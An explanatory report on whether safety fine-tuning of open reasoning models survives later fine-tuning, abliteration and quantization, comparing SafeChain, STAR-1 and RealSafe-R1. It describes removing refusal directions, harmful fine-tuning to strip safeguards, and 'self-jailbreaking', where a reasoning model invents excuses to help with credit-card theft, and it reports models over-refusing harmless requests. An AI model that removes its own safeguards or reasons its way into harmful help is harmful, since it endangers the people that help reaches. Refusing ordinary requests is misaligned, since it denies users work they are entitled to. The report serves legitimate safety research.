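# Whether Safety Fine-Tuning on Open Reasoning Models Survives Later Modification

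## What are safety fine-tunes and downstream modifications?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them, and outside groups sometimes add safety training of their own. After release, anyone can train the model further, edit it or compress it, and any of these changes may weaken the refusals, on purpose or by accident. How much safety remains afterwards matters to a group that wants to make open models safer and must decide whether to publish safety training data, a model already trained on it, or both.

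### Open-weight reasoning models

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Someone who downloads a model typically gets the trained weights without the materials used to produce them, so they can modify the model but not rebuild it.

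Most reasons for wanting a model's weights are ordinary. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it cited customers who want to host a model themselves or adapt it using their own data, which means modifying it.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and nobody can recall the copies. Since users can also trivially switch off any filter that ships alongside an open model, as the paper notes, any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

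A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to the use of extra computing power for these intermediate steps. The trace complicates safety work because a model can give harmful details in its trace and then decline the request in its answer, and anyone who runs the weights can read both.

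The leading open models of late 2026 are reasoning models, and they trail the closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the strongest open model on 3 December. It matched a benchmark score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The strongest open model from the United States, Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) ran Moonshot's model at three levels of reasoning effort and received the reasoning trace separately from the answer.

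How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one in computer security. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 on one coding benchmark (77.9 against 75.2) but about half as high on a benchmark of scientific work (35.7 against 70.2). So an open model whose refusals fail gives users roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had three to seven months earlier.

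### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Everything after that is post-training, which mainly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Moonshot, which develops the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes it on its Kimi blog as a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, post-trained with reinforcement learning across hundreds of task domains.

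A safety fine-tune is extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to reason about harm before it answers. The prompts and responses used in this training are called a safety dataset, and the resulting parameters are called safety-tuned weights. A group can publish either one without the other.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests generally still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that knowledge is difficult to remove once acquired. A safety fine-tune mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge, so a later change to the weights can bring harmful answers back without adding any harmful knowledge.

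Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For example, if one layer of a model is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid W of a million numbers, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 1,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 1,000. Training adjusts only the 20,000 numbers in A and B, which is 2% of the original count. Real layers are larger, and the percentage is often smaller.

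### Three ways people change a released model

A downstream modification is any change that someone other than the developer makes to a model's weights after release. Three kinds matter most here.

Companies, researchers and hobbyists fine-tune models further to make them better at particular tasks. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as mathematics problems or a firm's own documents, and is not intended to affect safety. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same methods to make a model comply with harmful requests.

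Abliteration goes after refusal itself. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and researchers can find a direction among them that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusal, usually by removing this refusal direction, and needs no ordinary training. The people who do it want a model that says yes. Some of them want help with something harmful, others are tired of a model that turns down innocent questions, and a few need such a model for safety research. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, for instance, used an "uncensored" open model to grade harmful text, because an ordinary one might have refused to read it. (Uncensored models can come from either abliteration or fine-tuning.)

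Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 15 at 4 bits, which can let it run on a single good graphics card instead of a rented server. Hobbyists quantize models to run them at home and companies do it to cut serving costs, but hardly anyone does it to change what a model refuses.

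When benign fine-tuning or quantization weakens a model's safety, it is therefore an accident, whereas harmful fine-tuning and abliteration are meant to weaken it. The two cases call for different tests. A company that weakens its model's refusals by accident would probably accept a remedy if offered one, so it makes sense to test what happens under typical use. Someone who wants the refusals gone will keep trying until they are. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult. Against a determined person, tamper resistance (how well a model's safeguards hold when someone changes its weights or activations) is largely a matter of how much data, computing power and skill the removal takes, and how much it damages the model.

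### What it means for safety to survive

Whether a safety fine-tune survived is a question about three measurements of the same model on the same harmful requests: before the safety fine-tune, after it, and after the later modification. The usual quantity is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. (The name stays even when the "attack" is just a plain question to a modified model.) The share of the safety gain that was left is then:

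share kept = (before − after modification) / (before − after safety fine-tune)

A hypothetical model might answer 60% of harmful requests at first, 5% after a safety fine-tune, and 40% after someone fine-tunes it again on other data. The safety fine-tune lowered the rate by 55 percentage points. After the later fine-tune, the rate is still 20 points below the original 60%, so about 36% (20/55) of the reduction remains.

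Leaving out any of the three measurements can badly mislead readers. Without the first, they see a rise from 5% to 40% but can't tell how much of the safety gain survived. If the model started at 60%, over a third of the gain remains. If it started at 41%, only about 3% remains. Without the second measurement, the fall from 60% to 40% looks like a modest success, and readers don't learn that the model was briefly much safer.

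The share can also be negative. If the modification had raised the rate to 70%, the share would be −18%, meaning that the model ended up less safe than it was before the safety fine-tune. The share is also noisy when the test is small. With 100 test requests, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and that alone means the share kept in the example could be anywhere from under 20% to over 50%. The share also means very little if the safety fine-tune lowered the rate by only a few points. For these reasons, and because a model that answers 40% of harmful requests is not safe whatever share of its safety training survived, the three rates are worth reporting along with the share.

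### Refusal, usefulness and the choice of judge

Attack success rate treats all responses that are not refusals much the same, so it can count useless answers as successful attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an earlier report that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When they read the full responses, they found mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

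Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and usefully a response complies with a harmful request. Another language model acts as judge. It decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

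Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores zero. A response that is not a refusal and is rated 2 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38. That response could count as a full success when measuring attack success rate.

To check the score, Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01. The researchers traced much of the exaggeration in earlier work to prompts that get around a model's safety training but also tend to make its answers worse. That finding concerns prompts and may not apply to changes in the weights. Few of their prompts worked well on the ordinary models, so they added an open model retrained to remove its safeguards,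 and it often gave harmful answers of high quality.

The choice of test requests also affects the results. The StrongREJECT set has 313, spread over six categories such as violence and disinformation, and its makers checked that the major developers' models refused all of them. Older sets were less carefully built. In one popular set of 520, 24 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and another set includes a question about cannabis that GPT-4 readily answers. A request that no model refuses raises the attack success rate at all three measurements, regardless of safety training. A person with internet access could give a good answer to any StrongREJECT request within an hour, so a high score shows that a model is willing and competent, but not that it could give expert help with, say, a biological weapon.

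Automated judges disagree even on identical responses. Mu ran six of them on two sets of responses that humans had labelled. On a set of 400 that included refusals, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and JADES, the best judge, 92.3%, though the JADES team had also built that set. The other set left out refusals, which makes judging harder, and humans counted 73 of its 330 responses as real successes. JailbreakBench, a widely used judge, matched the human labels on 85.5% of this set. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successes, of which some 30 were failures, and missed 18 real successes. Its overall success rate would be 26%, fairly close to the humans' 22%, because the two kinds of error partly offset each other.

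A mediocre judge can still measure survival accurately if its error rates stay constant. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. If the true success rates are 60% before safety fine-tuning, 5% after it and 40% after a later modification, the judge reports 58%, 14% and 42%. The share of the safety gain kept is (58 − 42)/(58 − 14), or 36%, the same as with the true rates. But a modification can change the kind of response a model gives, and with it the judge's error rate. If careless fine-tuning makes the model ramble where it used to refuse, a judge that mainly looks for refusals will flag much of the rambling as success. If wrong flags rise from 10% to 40% in the last measurement alone, the judge reports a true rate of 40% as 60%. The measured share kept then drops from 36% to slightly below zero, although the model is giving no more harmful help than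 before.

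## How are open reasoning models trained to be safe?

Most published research on this question uses the DeepSeek-R1 family of models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, along with smaller "distilled" models, which are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. The distilled models reason well but are poor at refusing harmful requests, because reasoning training tends to weaken a model's earlier safety training. They are also small enough for a university lab to retrain.

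Safety fine-tuning for a reasoning model has to cover the reasoning trace as well as the answer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the R1 family's responses to StrongREJECT requests and found that 35% were harmful in both trace and answer, while another 22% had a harmful trace but a safe answer. When they forced the 7-billion-parameter (7B) distilled model to skip its trace, the share of safe responses rose from 36% to 99.7% without further training. So the model could still refuse, but something about its reasoning usually stopped it from doing so. Because a reasoning model is of little use without its reasoning, most groups have instead tried to train these models to reason safely.

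### How a safety dataset is built

The usual method is to collect harmful requests, have a strong model write reasoning traces and answers to them, filter the results and fine-tune on what is left. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) describes an especially thorough version.

1. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing datasets, and removing duplicates left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The team wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request together with the matching policy, and wrote a trace and an answer.
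3. GPT-4o rated every result on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, under 6%, got top marks on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the team repeatedly dropped the example with the highest value of p_s × p_c, where p_s is the share of the data from the same source and p_c the share in the same category. (Examples from a source or category of below-average size were exempt.)
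4. They fine-tuned the distilled models on the request, trace and answer. The policy itself is not part of the training example, so the model has to learn to bring up the rules unprompted. For an 8B model this took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

Other groups do not use a written policy. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried giving R1 one for *RealSafe-R1*, but found that the model sometimes justified an unsafe request by placing it in a less restrictive category. They switched to requests that clearly deserved a refusal and told R1 to refuse when it noticed an obvious risk. For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues gave the 70B distilled model no safety instruction. They had it answer 50,000 requests five times each, and kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified all five responses as safe.

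SafeChain's filter therefore favours requests that the model already handled well. In *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) instead looked for requests that drew unsafe responses from the 8B distilled model, had GPT-4.1 rewrite those responses, and checked the rewrites with Llama-Guard. Their 13,604 training examples also include mathematics, code and factual questions.

### SafeChain, RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 compared

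The reasoning changes in this table are averages, in percentage points, calculated from each group's benchmark scores. The averages for RealSafe-R1 leave out TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness more than reasoning.

| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Source of requests | WildJailbreak | PKU-SafeRLHF (10,000 direct requests, chiefly from here) and JailbreakV-28k (5,000 jailbreaks) | 18 datasets |
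| Writer of the traces | 70B distilled model | DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse clear risks | DeepSeek-R1, given a policy |
| Filter | All five responses judged safe | Explicit refusal | Top marks on three criteria, then balancing |
| Models trained | 7B and 8B | Five, from 1.5B to 32B | Five, from 1.5B to 32B |
| Safety before and after | Safe on StrongREJECT: 36% to 53% (7B), 47% to 62% (8B) | StrongREJECT score: 0.25–0.62 to 0.00 | Safe on four benchmarks: 54% to 94% on average |
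| Change in reasoning | +4.6 (7B), +5.8 (8B) | −0.7 | −1.1 |

With STAR-1, the average share of safe responses rose from 54.0% to 94.0%. Wang and colleagues call this a 40% gain, meaning percentage points; the relative increase is 74%. The equivalent attack success rate fell from 46% to 6%. The smallest model gained 54.5 points and the largest 27.7, mainly because the larger models were safer to begin with.

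RealSafe-R1's perfect scores on plain harmful requests are less impressive because the safety fine-tune also made the models answer fewer harmless ones. On the 250 requests in the XSTest benchmark that sound dangerous but are harmless, the 7B model's rate of full answers fell from 90.0% to 9.6% after the fine-tune, and the 32B model's fell from 94.0% to 79.2%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals "slight", which seems inconsistent with the 7B result, and suggest that it may come from having no harmless requests in the training data. STAR-1 also causes some over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, two models answered 78% of harmless requests instead of 69%, but their share of safe responses dropped from 94.0% to 90.3%.

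SafeChain's apparent improvement in reasoning is probably an artefact too. Much of it comes from HumanEval, a coding test on which Jiang and colleagues measured the unmodified 7B model at 39%. Wang and colleagues measured the same model at 74% and found no change after training on SafeChain. Across the five reasoning tests Wang and colleagues ran, SafeChain lowered the 7B model's score by 0.7 points and the 1.5B model's by 4.2.

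Safety baselines vary just as much. Three groups ran the unmodified 8B model on StrongREJECT with some version of Llama-Guard as judge and found it safe on 32%, 47% and 59% of requests, so datasets are better compared within a single study. Wang and colleagues found the 7B model safe on 93% of requests after STAR-1 and 71% after the full SafeChain. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used AttaQ in *Beyond SFT*, a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. STAR-1 raised the 7B model's score from 0.37 to 0.76, and SafeChain left it at 0.37.

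STAR-1 did much worse when Tomar and colleagues re-tested it, training with LoRA and allowing shorter responses. On StrongREJECT, the 7B model was safe on 32% of requests before training, 31% after STAR-1 and 27% after SafeChain. UnsafeChain reached 58%, but its training data included other requests from the same benchmark. On JailbreakBench, which was not in UnsafeChain's training data, all three datasets scored within about three points of each other at every model size. Someone who downloads a safety dataset may therefore get much less benefit from it than its makers did.

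The results also transfer poorly to other model families. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the distilled model. Granite was the safer of the two before training but the less safe afterward. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

### Which kinds of safety data work

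Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data more directly in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which appeared at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026. They fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7B to 32B parameters on 1,000 responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones, varying how the reasoning traces for the harmful requests were written. They then tested each model on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and through two automated jailbreak methods, which produce prompts designed to get around safety training. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four models.

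| Traces in the safety data | Attack success rate | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tune | 58.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| R1's ordinary traces | 40.8 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| R1 with RealSafe-R1's instruction | 11.5 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| R1 with a stricter instruction | 5.7 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 6.8 | 63.7 | 6.9 |
| Traces that follow a fixed template | 4.2 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
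| Empty trace and a stock refusal | 31.5 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

R1's ordinary traces did poorly even though they had all passed a safety filter. The researchers traced this to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which R1 rejects the harmful request but wavers over how it is framed, such as a persona that a jailbreak asks the model to adopt. The safety filter removed most other risky patterns but raised the share of this one from 33% to 66%. In a test on the 7B model, removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation didn't help, while removing it as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Filtering that strictly would have kept only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed the instruction to R1 instead.

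Short and templated traces worked about as well as long ones, so length doesn't seem to matter much, but having some trace does. With an empty trace, the 7B model got no safer and the 32B model's score on a mathematics test fell from 92% to 52%. STAR-1 reports a similar pattern. Deleting the traces from its data lowered the share of safe responses by 36 points for the 1.5B model and 5 points for the 8B. In ordinary chat models, though, deleting the traces made the safety training work slightly better, which is a good reason to test results from chat models on reasoning models before assuming they carry over.

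The 100 harmless examples may also matter. With RealSafe-R1's own instruction, the 7B model in this study refused 5% of harmless XSTest requests, whereas the released RealSafe-R1 7B refuses 89%. The two tests are not identical, but the gap is very large. The differences among the four best kinds of data are too small to rank them with only 50 harmful questions per attack.

### The safety tax

The loss of reasoning ability after safety training is called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety fine-tuning, or zero if there is no drop. Chat models have a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, with a slight loss remaining even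 after remedies.

The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed reasoning trace and an immediate refusal. Training on it lowered the harmful share to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell 30.9 points, from 63.4% to 32.5%, which is below the accuracy of the ordinary chat model that s1.1-32B was built from. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left the harmful share at 30.8%.

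Huang and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between safety and reasoning may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. STAR-1 is strong evidence against that, since safety rose by 40 points while reasoning fell by about one. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) five times that of STAR-1, which might explain part of the reasoning loss they found. Small losses are also hard to measure. The AIME mathematics test, which nearly all of these studies use, has 30 questions a year, so one more wrong answer lowers a single run's score by 3.3 points.

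### Ways to lower the tax

One remedy is to change less of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three distilled models on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had badly damaged reasoning, but replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-ons to the model's layers. The models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones and kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight drops in a few cases. The smallest possible add-on was enough, and it adds only 2,000 numbers to a 1,000 by 1,000 layer.

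Their explanation is that refusing is a simple behaviour and reasoning a complicated one. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers of the 14B model, far more than refusal seems to need, and the surplus disturbed the reasoning. In a simplified linear model they derive

loss of the original ability ∝ (rank used − rank needed) / dimension of the original ability

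where rank is the number of directions that the add-on can change. The formula predicts that LoRA should protect reasoning, which has a high dimension, better than simpler abilities. Consistent with this, LoRA did not have the same benefit when they safety-tuned a chat model. They tested no jailbreaks, and the weak LoRA results of Tomar and colleagues suggest that the method depends a lot on how one applies it. If so small a change can add refusal, an equally small one might be able to remove it, but their experiments concern only adding it.

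Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, keeping STAR-1's requests but not its traces. The model wrote its own traces and answers, and a separate reward model scored each trace and answer together. The 7B distilled model scored 0.78 on AttaQ, against 0.76 with supervised training on STAR-1, and 0.66 against 0.59 on a second safety benchmark. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME test rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test stayed at 49.7%, whereas supervised training had lowered it to 47.5%. On Qwen3-8B the gains were smaller, and the science score fell by about a point.

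The researchers also measured how uncertain the model was about its next word after words like "wait" and "hmm", where its reasoning may change direction. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both reduced this uncertainty on harmful requests. On mathematics problems, supervised training lowered it from 3.12 to 2.73, while it was 3.00 after reinforcement learning. The researchers take this to mean that supervised training discourages the model from exploring other solutions. This is plausible, but the experiment was small, with models only up to 8B parameters, and did not test targeted jailbreaks. SAVeR² combines the two methods, starting with supervised training on safe reasoning and then rewarding responses that pass automatic checks.

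A third idea is to train a model on traces that resemble its own. Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain, which a DeepSeek model had written, lowered another DeepSeek distilled model's score on a science test by only 1.0 point, compared with 7.1 for s1.1-32B and 8.1 for a third model. But the DeepSeek model's share of harmful responses also fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1's text was more predictable to the DeepSeek model than to Granite, which could explain why STAR-1 worked better on the DeepSeek model. But SafeChain, RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 all use traces from a larger teacher. The success of reinforcement learning doesn't show that a model's own traces would reduce the loss of reasoning ability in ordinary supervised training, because reinforcement learning changes the training method as well as the source of the traces. *Mitigating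 Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the weights that matter most for reasoning are frozen during safety fine-tuning.

### Deliberative alignment in gpt-oss

All of these projects add safety training to a model that someone else has already released. A developer can also do this training before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse disallowed requests, resist jailbreaks and rank the developer's instructions above the user's.

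Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 borrow from this method. OpenAI's original version starts with supervised training on responses that follow the policy and then adds reinforcement learning. Of the ten safety-training projects in Tomar and colleagues' overview, only this one takes its reasoning traces from the base model instead of a separate teacher.

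The resulting models refuse harmful requests well by default. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers tested 32 models and ranked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b as the three safest. They attribute this to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. That may be right, but a ranking can't isolate the cause because the models differ in many other ways. For example, OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss pretraining data.

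OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss models warns that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals". The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b itself, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous the model could become in biology, chemistry and computer security. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability. The test measured the modified model's dangerous skills but not how much of its safety training remained.

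### What the projects released and tested

Most of the academic groups chose to release their data. The SafeChain, UnsafeChain, DirectRefusal and ACL study datasets are public, and Wang and colleagues promised to release STAR-1 for non-commercial research. RealSafe-R1 published the weights of all five models but announced no release of its 15,000 traces. OpenAI also published weights, but its deliberative alignment data is proprietary.

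The main evaluations of SafeChain, RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and UnsafeChain measure the models immediately after safety fine-tuning. None covers a model that someone later fine-tuned again, abliterated or quantized, so they provide only the first two of the three measurements needed to calculate how much safety survives.

STAR-1 would be a good starting point for that third measurement because its 40-point gain is large enough that a partial loss would be visible. SafeChain would be a poor choice because it raised the 7B model's StrongREJECT score by only 17 points. The test has about 310 requests, so the sampling error is nearly 6 points in either direction, a third of that gain.

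## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken safety?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety, and researchers have known this about chat models since 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through this harmless data, both models gave more harmful responses. The researchers warned that attackers might look for whichever harmless data weakens safety most, and a filter for harmful content would let that data through.

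How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, the study's threshold for weakened refusal. With LoRA, two collections of everyday instructions raised that share by a median of 22 points, and a collection of coding instructions by 15. Grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began to explain after training on 1,600 everyday instructions, but still refused after the same amount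 of training on GSM8K.

Whether a dataset is risky can depend on the model, though. GSM8K raised the share by 23 to 35 points in one of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that it weakened safety in Llama-2 and Mistral as well. Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tune with three random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training examples, and the results for the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model could fulfill either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests after otherwise identical training. So a company that fine-tunes a model once and finds its refusals intact can't assume that the next run will preserve them.

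Average effects can be modest. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32% to 40% across five model families and four harmless tasks. Those models had less safety to lose, since nearly a third of attacks already worked before fine-tuning.

### Self-jailbreaking

Training a chat model to reason can weaken its safety much more. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine open reasoning models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, with the models they were trained from. The nine included three sizes of s1.1, two distilled R1 models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron, and their reasoning training covered subjects such as mathematics, code and science. Every model received the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak, and GPT-5 rated the final answers without the reasoning traces. The attack success rate was under 5% for the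 starting models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

GPT-5 rated answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack, a low bar that included answers giving only vague guidance. Even so, little of the original safety can have survived. Yong and Bach didn't measure the models before their first safety training, so the exact share kept is unknown, but it has an upper limit. s1.1-7B, whose reasoning training used only 1,000 examples, had an attack success rate of 80%. If the model had answered every request before its safety training, the share kept would be (100 − 80)/(100 − 5), or 21%, and with any lower starting rate it would be less.

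In many cases the model's trace contained an excuse for helping, a behaviour Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. When they asked s1.1-7B for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model wrote in its trace that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. It then helped. In other traces, the model treated the request as fiction or as a hypothetical, imagined a good outcome, or speculated about legal exceptions. The researchers searched the s1.1 training data for common phrases of this kind, such as "maybe the user", and found none, so the model probably didn't copy the habit from its training examples.

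The models could still label harmful requests correctly. When Yong and Bach asked whether each request was safe or unsafe, the reasoning models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. That test had only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The traces are better evidence, since more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces correctly describe the request as harmful or illegal.

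Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses cause the harmful answers by examining the internal activations of s1.1-7B. They identified one direction that tracks compliance and another that tracks how harmful the request appears to the model. In 102 cases they had checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. They then returned to the same point in each trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences changed neither score by more than 0.2. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also restored many refusals. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the excuses help cause the harmful answers in this one model.

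Self-jailbreaking sentences turned up in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so they don't explain every failure. Yet Jiang and colleagues had found that the 7B distilled model became almost completely safe when they forced it to skip its trace, which suggests that the trace plays a part in nearly every failure. GPT-5 caught 93% of the traces in which humans had found an excuse, so missed excuses seem a less likely explanation for the gap than traces that lead to a harmful answer without any excuse. This may happen because the model just starts working on the request as it would on a mathematics problem.

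Reasoning data does not always do this much damage. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model s1.1-7B is also based on, on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, ten times as many as were used for s1.1-7B. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 13% to 25%, and for the 3B version from 10% to 20%. Part of the gap between 25% and 80% is probably due to this study's judge, which counted only answers that fulfilled the request. The requests and the training recipe also differed.

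Zhu and colleagues also tested a 14B Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and a second dataset, and report that the problem did not appear. They define the problem as a loss of safety without a loss of reasoning ability, so a model whose reasoning also got worse doesn't count as having it, even if the model became less safe. Gemma, for example, had mixed safety results and lost accuracy in mathematics. Ministral is a clearer exception because it gave no more harmful answers than before, although its reasoning got much worse.

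### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers can turn a chat model into a reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces or by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Distillation is usually supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model. If one of these methods preserved a model's refusals, developers could choose it and avoid much of the damage to safety without extra work.

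Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ten reasoning models from these three routes with five ordinary chat models, and every route made something worse. These are some of their averages, in percent, for neutral prompts:

| | Chat models | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of responses | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
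| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Simple moral questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

Supervised training did the most damage overall, and reinforcement learning did the most damage on stereotyping. Distillation improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal details, distilled models leaked such details in 5% of cases, against 22% for the chat models. Kini and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests only in distilled models, whose safety score fell from 80% to 20%. Their results therefore don't show how the three training methods compare on refusal.

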